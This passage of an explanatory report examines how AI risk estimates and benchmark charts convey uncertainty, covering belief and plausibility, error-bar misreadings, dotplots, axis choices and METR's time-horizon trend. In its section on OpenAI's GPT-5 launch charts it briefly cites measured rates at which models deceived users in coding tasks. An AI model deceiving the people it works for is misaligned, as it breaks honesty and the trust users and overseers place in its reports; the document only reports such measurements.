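CSET illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The ordinary probability depends on what the person assumes about the unseen sides. If one of the three has a star, like the sides already seen, the probability is 1/3. If each has an even chance of having one, it is 5/12. Belief and plausibility don't require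 either assumption, and once the person has seen all six sides, both equal the ordinary probability.

For an AI risk, suppose the evidence gives 0.2 support to the claim that a model will cause a certain harm, and 0.3 support to the claim that it won't. The belief is 0.2 and the plausibility is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The remaining 0.5 is uncommitted, because the evidence doesn't favor either side. The table compares this case with three others, using a 5% cutoff for taking precautions:

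| Support for harm | Support against | Belief | Plausibility | Uncommitted | Compared with a 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Both above: take precautions |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.08 | One on each side: more evidence could decide it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | One on each side: nothing is known |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Both above: an ordinary probability of 40% |

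A probability range of 20% to 70% would have the same endpoints as the first row and would lead to the same choice in many decisions. But a reader can't tell whether such a range is a confidence interval, the spread of several experts' opinions, or one person's sense of the limits. Belief and plausibility at least specify how each endpoint arose. Readers shouldn't take the midpoint, 45%, as the best estimate in either format, though many probably would.

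"Low confidence" conveys much less. It would suit both the first and third rows, and it would still suit the first if the 0.2 and the 0.3 changed places. A reader learns that the evidence is thin, but not which conclusion it favors.

Belief and plausibility make some AI companies' statements easier to understand. When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out a critical cyber capability in Astra, it was in effect saying that the capability was plausible. The statement was compatible with strong evidence of the capability or with none. Anthropic's change of rating also makes sense in these terms. To use invented numbers, if the support for catastrophic harm stayed at 0.001 while the support against it fell from 0.99 to 0.95 because the company trusted its tests less, belief would remain at 0.001 but plausibility would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. A company that published both figures would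 show readers that its evidence of safety had weakened even though its evidence of danger had not grown.

Under the proposal, assigning 0.2 to a set of test results takes judgment, unlike counting the sides of a die, so Gold's objection to invented numbers applies here too. CSET regards the familiar vocabulary as an advantage, but it could mislead people. In ordinary English, "plausibility 0.7" sounds like a claim that something will probably happen, but it could mean that nobody has looked for evidence against it.

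Combining several experts' judgments is also risky. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated this with Dempster's original rule, which discards the combinations in which sources contradict each other and rescales the rest. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumor 1%. Another is 99% sure of a concussion and also gives a tumor 1%. The tumor is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule treats it as certain, although both think it very unlikely. Later methods handle such conflict differently. But experts on AI catastrophe disagree about as sharply as these doctors, so a combined figure should always appear with the individual judgments behind it.

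CSET's simplest recommendation is that policymakers ask two extra questions, how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A regulator could ask both of a company that reports a "low" risk, without using any of the mathematics. If the company has strong evidence that the harm won't occur, the rating has some support. If it has little evidence either way, "low" mostly means that the risk is unknown.

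## How readers interpret graphs of uncertainty

A graph can quickly show how uncertain an estimate is, but only to readers who know what its marks mean. The most common design adds an error bar, a thin line above and below each result. A developer could chart the fictional model as a solid bar up to its pass rate of 62%, with an error bar from 46% to 78% and a dashed line at the alert threshold of 75%. The error bar crosses the dashed line, so a careful reader can see that the model may be over the threshold. Many readers, including scientists, would probably draw a different conclusion.

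### What an error bar stands for

Error bars look the same whatever they measure. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux) distinguishes descriptive error bars, which show how spread out the data are, from inferential ones, which show how precisely the data estimate the true average. Standard deviations, which measure how far individual results typically lie from their average, are descriptive, while standard errors and confidence intervals are inferential. Collecting more data shortens inferential bars but doesn't make the individual results more alike.

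Scientists use both kinds of error bars and don't always say which. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) examined 163 papers from a data visualization conference. Of the 46 that graphed averages, 22 had unlabeled error bars, even though the papers were by specialists in making charts.

A reader's conclusion can depend on whether a graph's error bars show standard errors or 95% confidence intervals. Suppose one model passes 60% of 100 independent tasks and another passes 74% of a different 100. Bars showing one standard error run from 55% to 65% and from 70% to 78%, with a clear gap between them. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 50% to 70% and from 65% to 83%.

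The difference between two independent results is statistically significant if their 95% intervals don't overlap, but it may or may not be if they do. Many people mistakenly take an overlap to mean there is no real difference. The intervals for these two models overlap, yet if the models were equally good, a gap of 14 points or more would appear only about 3% of the time, which most scientists would call statistically significant.

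In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) tested whether scientists understand error bars. They invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars, and asked them to adjust the figure until the averages were just far enough apart to be significantly different. The 473 responses showed that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions and did not adequately distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals. Many also did not appreciate that it matters whether the two averages come from independent groups.

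Executives and regulators usually have less practice with error bars than researchers do. Error bars therefore need a label, but a label may not be enough.

### Values inside and outside the bar

When a bar chart shows an average, the bar runs from zero up to that average, and the individual results lie both above and below its tip. Newman and Scholl reported in 2012 that people nevertheless judge a value inside the bar to be more likely than a value outside it that is equally far from the average. This is known as the within-the-bar bias. One explanation is that a bar looks like a container, so people assume the data are in it.

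Correll and Gleicher tested whether the bias also affects inferences about a true average, and whether other graphs avoid it. They compared bar charts with three alternatives:

- **A modified box plot** has a box for the 50% confidence interval and lines extending to the 95% interval.
- **A gradient plot** is a band of color that is solid within the 95% interval and fades out beyond it.
- **A violin plot** is a symmetrical shape that is widest at the likeliest values and narrows toward the unlikely ones.

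In the first experiment, 96 people each saw 36 graphs, each showing a single result, such as a poll, with a red dot marking a possible outcome. People who saw bar charts rated dots below the average as significantly more likely than dots the same distance above it, but people who saw the other three types of graph did not. Participants also predicted whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the dot. They gave the answer the data supported in 83% of trials with bar charts and in 87% to 89% with the other graphs.

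In another experiment, with 48 people, researchers removed the error bar and gave the margin of error in text below the chart. This got rid of the bias but made the answers much worse. With the possible outcome also in text, people predicted in the right direction 92% of the time when they could see the error bar and only 62% of the time when they couldn't. Those who couldn't see it were also more confident, at 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9. A company that replaces the error bars in its charts with a footnote could well cause the same problem.

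The third experiment was closest to how people use benchmark charts. Another 96 people compared two results, such as polls for rival candidates, and predicted who would win and by how much. They picked the leader 95% of the time with every type of graph. They expected more lopsided outcomes and were somewhat more confident with bar charts, even when the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. These effects were small. Average confidence was 5.21 out of 7 with bar charts and between 5.02 and 5.07 with the others.

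Correll and Gleicher recommend gradient or violin plots, and their participants did better with them even though the plots were unfamiliar. The pale areas of a gradient plot show less likely values, so using one doesn't conflict with the earlier advice against paler colors for uncertain ratings.

Researchers have also described the bar-tip limit error, a cruder mistake in which people take the top of the bar to be the highest value in the data. Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* found the within-the-bar bias without this error. A person can therefore understand that some results lie above the bar and still underestimate how many.

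### Precise averages and unpredictable results

Readers can understand that an error bar shows uncertainty but misunderstand what is uncertain. Graphs usually show how precisely researchers have measured an average, but many readers think they show how much individual results vary. With enough data, researchers can measure an average very precisely even when individual results vary widely.

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) used an imaginary sport to measure how much this matters. Two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice, and the one whose boulder goes farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 meters, so renting the special boulder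 raised the chance of beating an opponent with the standard one only from 50% to 57%. That increase was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars on average.

Everyone saw the same two averages, but the error bars differed. Some people saw 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides, which extended about a meter on each side of the average. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover about 95% of individual slides. For the standard boulder, the prediction interval ran from 70 to 130 meters.

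The first experiment had 1,743 participants after Hofman and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check. When the caption described only what was in the graph, people who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars for it. People who saw prediction intervals said 67% and offered 50. Both groups were too optimistic, but those who saw confidence intervals came close to treating a slight advantage as a certain win.

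Other participants had a caption that described both kinds of interval. This narrowed the difference between the two graphs but did not close it, with average offers of 72 and 54. *Not a panacea*, a study of medical students who read text-only research abstracts, similarly found that adding averages, standard deviations and a measure of effect size did not reliably reduce the number of misconceptions. In one medical example, at least 61% of the students inferred that a result mattered clinically because it was statistically significant.

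Hofman and colleagues then tested two more graphs on another 1,830 people. One showed confidence intervals on an axis long enough to fit the individual slides, which made the gap between the averages look small. The other was an animation of individual slides. Average offers for the special boulder were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the longer axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Stretching the axis is easy, but it lowered offers only about half as much as showing the individual results did.

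Some participants in this experiment had a much better boulder, one that would win 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation estimated this chance fairly accurately. People who saw confidence intervals gave an average estimate only 3 percentage points higher than for the slightly better boulder, although the true chance was 19 points higher. Many had already given answers near 100% for the weaker boulder, so they could not raise their estimates much.

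Experts make the same mistake. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about an average could significantly overestimate the effects of treatments. Also showing the variability of outcomes made their perceptions more accurate, and on average it didn't appear to change their other impressions of the findings. This is good evidence for including both, since a company can do so without making its results seem less important.

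Showing only the variability would be a mistake for AI risk, however. Suppose an uplift study scores novices' plans for a dangerous procedure from 0 to 100, and a plan must score at least 95 to work. Novices average 50 without a model and 54 with one, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. The 95% prediction intervals, 21 to 79 and 25 to 83, overlap almost completely, so a reader would probably conclude that the model hardly matters. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the share of novices who reach 95 more than doubles, from about 0.13% to 0.31%.

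Hofman and colleagues chose their questions to suit people making decisions for themselves, and note that policymakers may care more about the average across a group. Someone worried about catastrophe needs to know how many people would pass the danger threshold, which neither kind of error bar shows clearly. The chart should mark that threshold and give the share of people beyond it in each group.

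### Ranges and cones

Readers given a range such as "46% to 78%" have to guess which values within it are likely. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for UK government analysts, warns that they may think every value is equally likely. If the range comes with a best estimate, they may instead assume that the probability falls in a straight line on each side of it. For the fictional model, a reader who thought all the values were equally likely would put the chance of being above 75% at about 9%, compared with the developer's 6%. That error is fairly harmless here, but only because both figures are above 5%, the chance at which the developer acts.

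The toolkit also advises analysts not to use 95% intervals by default, and to ask how much risk the decision maker wants to plan for. This advice is useful for alert thresholds. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance above its upper end, so a threshold could fall just inside the interval when the chance of exceeding it was only 3%. A developer that takes precautions when that chance reaches 5% should draw a 90% interval, which leaves 5% above the upper end. For the fictional model, this interval runs from 48% to 76%. The 75% threshold is just inside it, which correctly indicates that the developer should act.

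Some readers don't realize that a range expresses uncertainty. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people weather forecasts with a range for a single temperature, such as the daytime high. Some of those who saw the range as a graphic mistook its two ends for confident forecasts of the day's high and the night's low.

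METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 expresses uncertainty about a single number, the length of task the model could complete half the time. Readers new to the subject might instead think that the model handles tasks of anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. A sentence beginning "Our best estimate could be wrong by this much" would make that misreading less likely.

Hurricane forecasters draw a widening cone on a map to show where the center of a storm may go. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain further into the future, and the center stays inside it only about two-thirds of the time. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people can misread the cone as showing the storm's size. Others treat its edge as the boundary of danger, although wind, rain and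 surge can reach far beyond it.

Padilla and colleagues also tested maps that showed many possible storm tracks instead of the cone. People's judgments then reflected the underlying probabilities better. But people could give too much weight to a single track if it passed through the place they were asked about, even though a town on a track is not in much more danger than a town just beside it.

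Graphs of AI capability forecasts often show a similar widening band. By analogy, some readers may think that a wider band means a more capable model, or that nothing can happen outside the band. Drawing several possible paths instead would avoid the first misreading, but the forecaster would then have to explain that the paths are examples and that outcomes between them are just as possible.

### Counting dots

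Another approach, the quantile dotplot, shows a probability distribution as a fixed number of dots that readers can count, instead of as areas or lines. Each dot represents an equal share of the probability, so with 20 dots, each represents 5%. Jessica Hullman explains in *Subtleties of discretized density plots* that counting spares readers from judging areas under a curve, which people often do badly.

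To build a 20-dot plot for the fictional model, the developer starts with its estimate of the true pass rate, a bell curve centered on 62% with a standard error of 8.4 points. It divides the probability into 20 equal slices and puts a dot at the middle of each. The first dot goes at the value with 2.5% of the probability below it, the second at the value with 7.5% below it, and so on up to 97.5%. On a bell curve, the lowest of these is 1.96 standard errors below the center, at 45.5%, and the highest is 1.96 above it, at 78.5%. The developer then stacks dots that are close together, which gives these columns:

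| True pass rate | Dots |
|---|---|
| 45–50% | 2 |
| 50–55% | 2 |
| 55–60% | 4 |
| 60–65% | 5 |
| 65–70% | 4 |
| 70–75% | 2 |
| 75–80% | 1 |

One of the 20 dots is above the 75% threshold, so a reader can see that the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 20 without knowing what a standard error is.

Researchers developed these plots for bus riders. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a rider who is willing to miss 2 buses out of 20 counts two dots from the left to find when to be at the stop. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such plots lead to better decisions. Participants decided when to go to the stop using an imitation of a real bus app, which had one of ten displays that either showed or omitted the uncertainty. The experimenters then simulated the bus's arrival, and participants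 could earn more by waiting less.

People who saw 50-dot plots earned an average of 97% of what the best possible strategy would have earned, 5 percentage points more (95% interval 2 to 8 points) than people whose app gave only a single predicted time. The dot-plot group's decisions were also more consistent. People who read a text description of the uncertainty did less well, and their results depended on which probability the text gave.

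Cumulative plots did nearly as well as dots. A cumulative plot is a rising curve that shows, for each value on the bottom axis, the chance that the true value is no higher. Earlier work had suggested that the public would find these curves difficult, but in this experiment they did better than ordinary bell-shaped curves and plain intervals. They are particularly useful for finding the chance that a value exceeds a threshold. A reader could find 75% on the bottom axis, go up to the curve, read 94%, and conclude that there is a 6% chance the fictional model is above 75%.

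People with the best displays also improved with practice, by about 5 percentage points during the experiment, as they saw whether they had caught their buses. That gain is as large as the average advantage over the app that showed no uncertainty. A board member who sees one dotplot a year, without such feedback, may benefit much less.

Countable displays can also make very little difference. In *Let's Gamble*, Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley had 300 people choose between lotteries and guaranteed payments, with the odds shown in text or in one of five charts. People who saw icon arrays, which are grids of symbols with some filled in, came closest to valuing each lottery at its average payout. The typical person with an icon array matched that value exactly, but the typical person with only text was less than 2% below it. With every display, people took too many gambles with poor odds and were too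 cautious when the odds were good.

A more basic limitation of dots for AI is that they are too coarse to show small probabilities. A 20-dot plot has one dot above the threshold whether the chance is 3% or 7%, so it can't show whether the fictional model is over the developer's 5% cutoff. A 100-dot plot would have six dots above the threshold, so readers could see that the model is over the cutoff. But even a 100-dot plot would have no dots for an event with a 0.3% chance, such as the severe attack in the matrix example, and readers might conclude that the attack was impossible. The developer would need about 1,000 dots for three of them to represent the attack, and it would do better to print the number instead.

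### Animated outcomes

In 2015, Hullman and colleagues proposed showing uncertainty with animation. Each frame of a hypothetical outcome plot shows one random draw from the distribution, so likelier outcomes appear more often. Viewers see the variation directly and don't need to interpret an error bar. Hofman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who watched these animations gave more accurate estimates of how often one quantity would exceed another than people who saw error bars or violin plots did.

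The boulder experiment was well suited to animation because participants could watch how often the special boulder went farther, but the animation was not significantly better than a still picture with prediction intervals, either for the offers people made or for their estimates of their chance of winning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing individual outcomes, with or without movement. A still picture is also easier to put in a report and to check later.

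Animation is even less practical for showing rare events. The boulder animation ran at 2.5 frames a second. At that speed, an event with a 1 in 20 chance would appear about every 8 seconds, but one with a 0.3% chance would appear about once every 2 minutes and 13 seconds. About four out of five people who watched for half a minute would never see it. Animation could help explain why a benchmark score changes from one run to the next, but it is a poor way to show the chance of a catastrophe.

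### Likely mistakes with AI benchmark charts

These experiments used boulders, buses, elections and storms, so applying their results to AI benchmark charts is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the within-the-bar bias, which appeared with polls, snowfall and financial returns. On the fictional model's chart, the threshold of 75% is 13 points above the top of the bar. Under the developer's estimate, a true pass rate near 75% is exactly as likely as one near 49%, but a reader with this bias would think 75% less likely because it is outside the bar. Models that haven't crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities usually score below it, so the bias would tend to make readers underestimate the danger.

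The bias would work the other way for safeguards. If a chart showed the share of harmful requests a model refuses, with the minimum acceptable rate marked below the top of the bar, readers would tend to overestimate the chance that the true rate was too low. A developer can avoid both errors by replacing the solid bar with a point and keeping the error bar.

Overlapping error bars probably mislead people most when they compare models, because developers usually give every model the same tasks. Suppose a successor to the fictional model passes 68 of the same 100 tasks, up from 62, and that the tasks are independent. The two error bars would overlap heavily, and most readers would dismiss the difference. But if the successor passed every task its predecessor passed and six more, the evidence of improvement would be fairly strong, because six differences between equally good models would all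 favor the same one only about 3% of the time. If instead the successor passed 26 tasks that its predecessor failed and failed 20 that its predecessor passed, the difference could easily be luck. The chart would look the same in both cases, so the developer should also report the difference between the models with its own interval.

Readers may also mistake a precise score for evidence that a model is reliable. A test of 10,000 tasks can give an interval of 61% to 63% for the model's success rate, which looks as though the developer knows exactly what the model will do. Yet the model fails more than a third of the tasks, and the interval doesn't show which ones. Someone deciding whether to let the model run a power station's computers would need to see how its results vary between kinds of task and between repeated runs.

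Perhaps the most serious mistake would be to assume that the error bar covers all the uncertainty, including problems such as weak elicitation. The UK toolkit tells analysts not to present a range as final if they know it omits substantial uncertainties, and to show the largest source of doubt most prominently even if they can't quantify it. For the fictional model, including the developer's doubts about elicitation raised the chance of being over the threshold to 11%, which would put a second dot above the line in the 20-dot plot.

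## Axes, scales and trend lines in AI charts

In OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 in August 2025, some bars in the charts did not match their printed numbers. FlowingData (2025) pointed out that on a chart of coding scores, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, though it should have been more than twice as tall. A chart of how often models deceived users had a similar fault.

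| Result | Printed value | How OpenAI drew the bar | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without extended thinking, coding | 52.8% | Taller than o3's | 52.8% |
| o3, coding | 69.1% | Same height as GPT-4o's | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, coding | 30.8% | Same height as o3's | 30.8% |
| GPT-5, deception in coding tasks | 50.0% | Shorter than o3's | 16.5% |
| o3, deception in coding tasks | 47.4% | Taller than GPT-5's | 47.4% |

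The coding chart had correct numbers but incorrect bars. The deception chart had the wrong number for GPT-5, and OpenAI's written announcement gave the correct figure, 16.5%. Viewers who noticed a mismatch between a bar and its number therefore couldn't tell which to believe.

Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that OpenAI apologized for its launch charts and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the error a "mega chart screwup". The charts printed a deception rate of 50% for GPT-5, which made the model look worse than it was, since the correct rate was about a third of that. Tech.co mistakenly wrote that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

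### Bars that don't start at zero

A bar chart can mislead even when every value is plotted correctly. People compare bars by length, so an axis that starts above zero exaggerates the differences between them. If a model passes 62% of its tasks and its successor passes 68%, the successor's bar is about 10% longer on an axis starting at zero, but four times as long on an axis starting at 60%.

Warning people about truncated axes helps only partly. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged the differences between bars. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants saw larger differences when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it to participants, and even doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible.

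People judge differences to be larger when a chart's y-axis doesn't start at zero, even if the chart marks the cut. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020) found this in *Truncating the Y-Axis: Threat or Menace?*, which tested designs with explicit visual signs of the truncation. They also found the effect in line charts, so a company can't avoid it just by replacing bars with lines.

Starting a chart's axis at zero can hide important differences. Suppose one set of safeguards blocks 99% of attempted jailbreaks and another blocks 99.9%. Their bars would look almost identical, although ten times as many attempts get past the first set. A developer should instead chart the share of attempts that get through (1% and 0.1%), still starting the axis at zero.

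### Logarithmic axes

Each step along a linear axis adds the same amount, while each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 hour to 2 hours is therefore the same as from 8 hours to 16. A quantity that doubles every six months appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper on a linear axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic one.

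Many readers, including scientists, find logarithmic axes difficult. Menge and colleagues surveyed members of the largest US organization of professional ecologists, using graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. Sutherland and colleagues report that 93% of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones.

Charts of AI progress usually have dates along the bottom and only one logarithmic axis, which may make them easier to read than charts with two. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) tested this layout on the American public. About 41% of people who saw COVID-19 deaths on a logarithmic scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with about 84% of those who saw the same data on a linear scale. The choice of scale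 also changed people's policy preferences.

Logarithmic axes can show very different values on one chart and make it easy to see whether the growth rate is steady. METR, for example, measures AI models by the length of task they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's result as 4 minutes, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, or 180 times as long. On a linear chart 18 centimeters tall, GPT-4's point would be 1 millimeter from the bottom, and readers couldn't see whether progress up to then had been fast or slow.

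A logarithmic axis is better for a forecaster studying the growth rate. An executive who wants to know how much more the latest model can do would probably learn more from a sentence giving the old and new values. On any logarithmic chart, it helps to label the axis with ordinary values, such as "1 hour" and "10 hours", as Menge and colleagues recommend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The chart has influenced politics as well as research. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders.

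To measure time horizons, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow person. Each task typically has about four attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

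METR then runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the model's chance of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

For example, if a model has an α of 3 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes, log₂(t) is 5 and the time horizon is 32 minutes. METR also reports the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which for this model would be about 6.5 minutes. The 50% figure could badly mislead a reader who needs a reliable model. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

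### Why the estimates are so uncertain

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model sometimes fails. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 blog post, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for leading models that year. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem of too few failures, so a much longer horizon would fit its results almost as well. Cotra explains that METR also had to guess more often how long the longest tasks take people. The interval mentioned earlier, 5.3 to 66 hours, extends 54 hours above the 12-hour estimate and less than 7 below it. A logarithmic axis makes the interval look less lopsided, because the part above the estimate appears only about twice as long as the part below.

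METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

The results also depend on how METR analyzes the data. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

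*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if the human completion times are wrong. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

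If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and the slope would make recent progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

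### Common misreadings

MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complex, as Newsroom America reported. METR corrects several mistakes on its own page:

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It refers to how long a person would need, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.
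- It doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.
- It doesn't apply to all intellectual work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different.
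- An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than experienced staff, and most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score.
- A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately.

The mistake about 50% could be particularly harmful in a risk assessment. An executive might think a model that fails half the time is too unreliable to help an attacker, when it could succeed every time on the tasks the attacker needs.

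### What the trend line adds

METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, then plots them against those dates and fits a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The line's slope gives the doubling time. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did.

That supports the line as a description of the past, but extending it assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of where it would level off. The chart is therefore little help in predicting a slowdown before it begins.

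Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an article about METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier periods give slower rates. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. The choice of period makes a large difference to a forecast that starts from one work week:

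| Basis for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 work weeks |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 work weeks |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 work weeks |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 work weeks |

An error in today's horizon matters less for forecasting dates than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon were lower by a factor of 2.3, the forecast dates would be a little over four months later, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further the forecaster extends the line.

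The baseline period also affects claims that progress is speeding up. By ryan_greenblatt's figures, progress in 2025 was about 37% faster than in 2024, but 56% faster than over the longer history. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast likewise depends on its baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Anyone who publishes a trend should give the dates next to it and explain why they chose them.

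The choice of companies can have a similar effect. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) charts the combined revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, although the line looks fairly straight. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, as it was growing about 10-fold a year while OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold.

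Suppose one company starts with 90% of two companies' combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A capability chart that follows the best model from any company could steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR also warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, since it lacks the capacity to test every release.

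Extending the trend has led to forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, allowing for faster recent growth, and put the 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, which was roughly Cotra's 80th percentile, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

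Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite criticism, that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, gives leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

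This is a serious warning against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of real work, but the gap probably overstates the error. The 26.7 hours came from a conversion, not from METR's own tests, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. Experienced employees also work faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as shorter. Decision makers should still ask for results from real work before relying on the trend line.

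### When a test nears its maximum

A trend line on a percentage scale has to flatten as scores approach 100%, even if models keep improving. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very difficult mathematics, with a score of 98%, and that it scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench. A successor could be far more capable and add almost nothing to these scores. A reader who saw the flat lines might conclude that progress had stopped, or that AI had mastered mathematics, reasoning or hacking.

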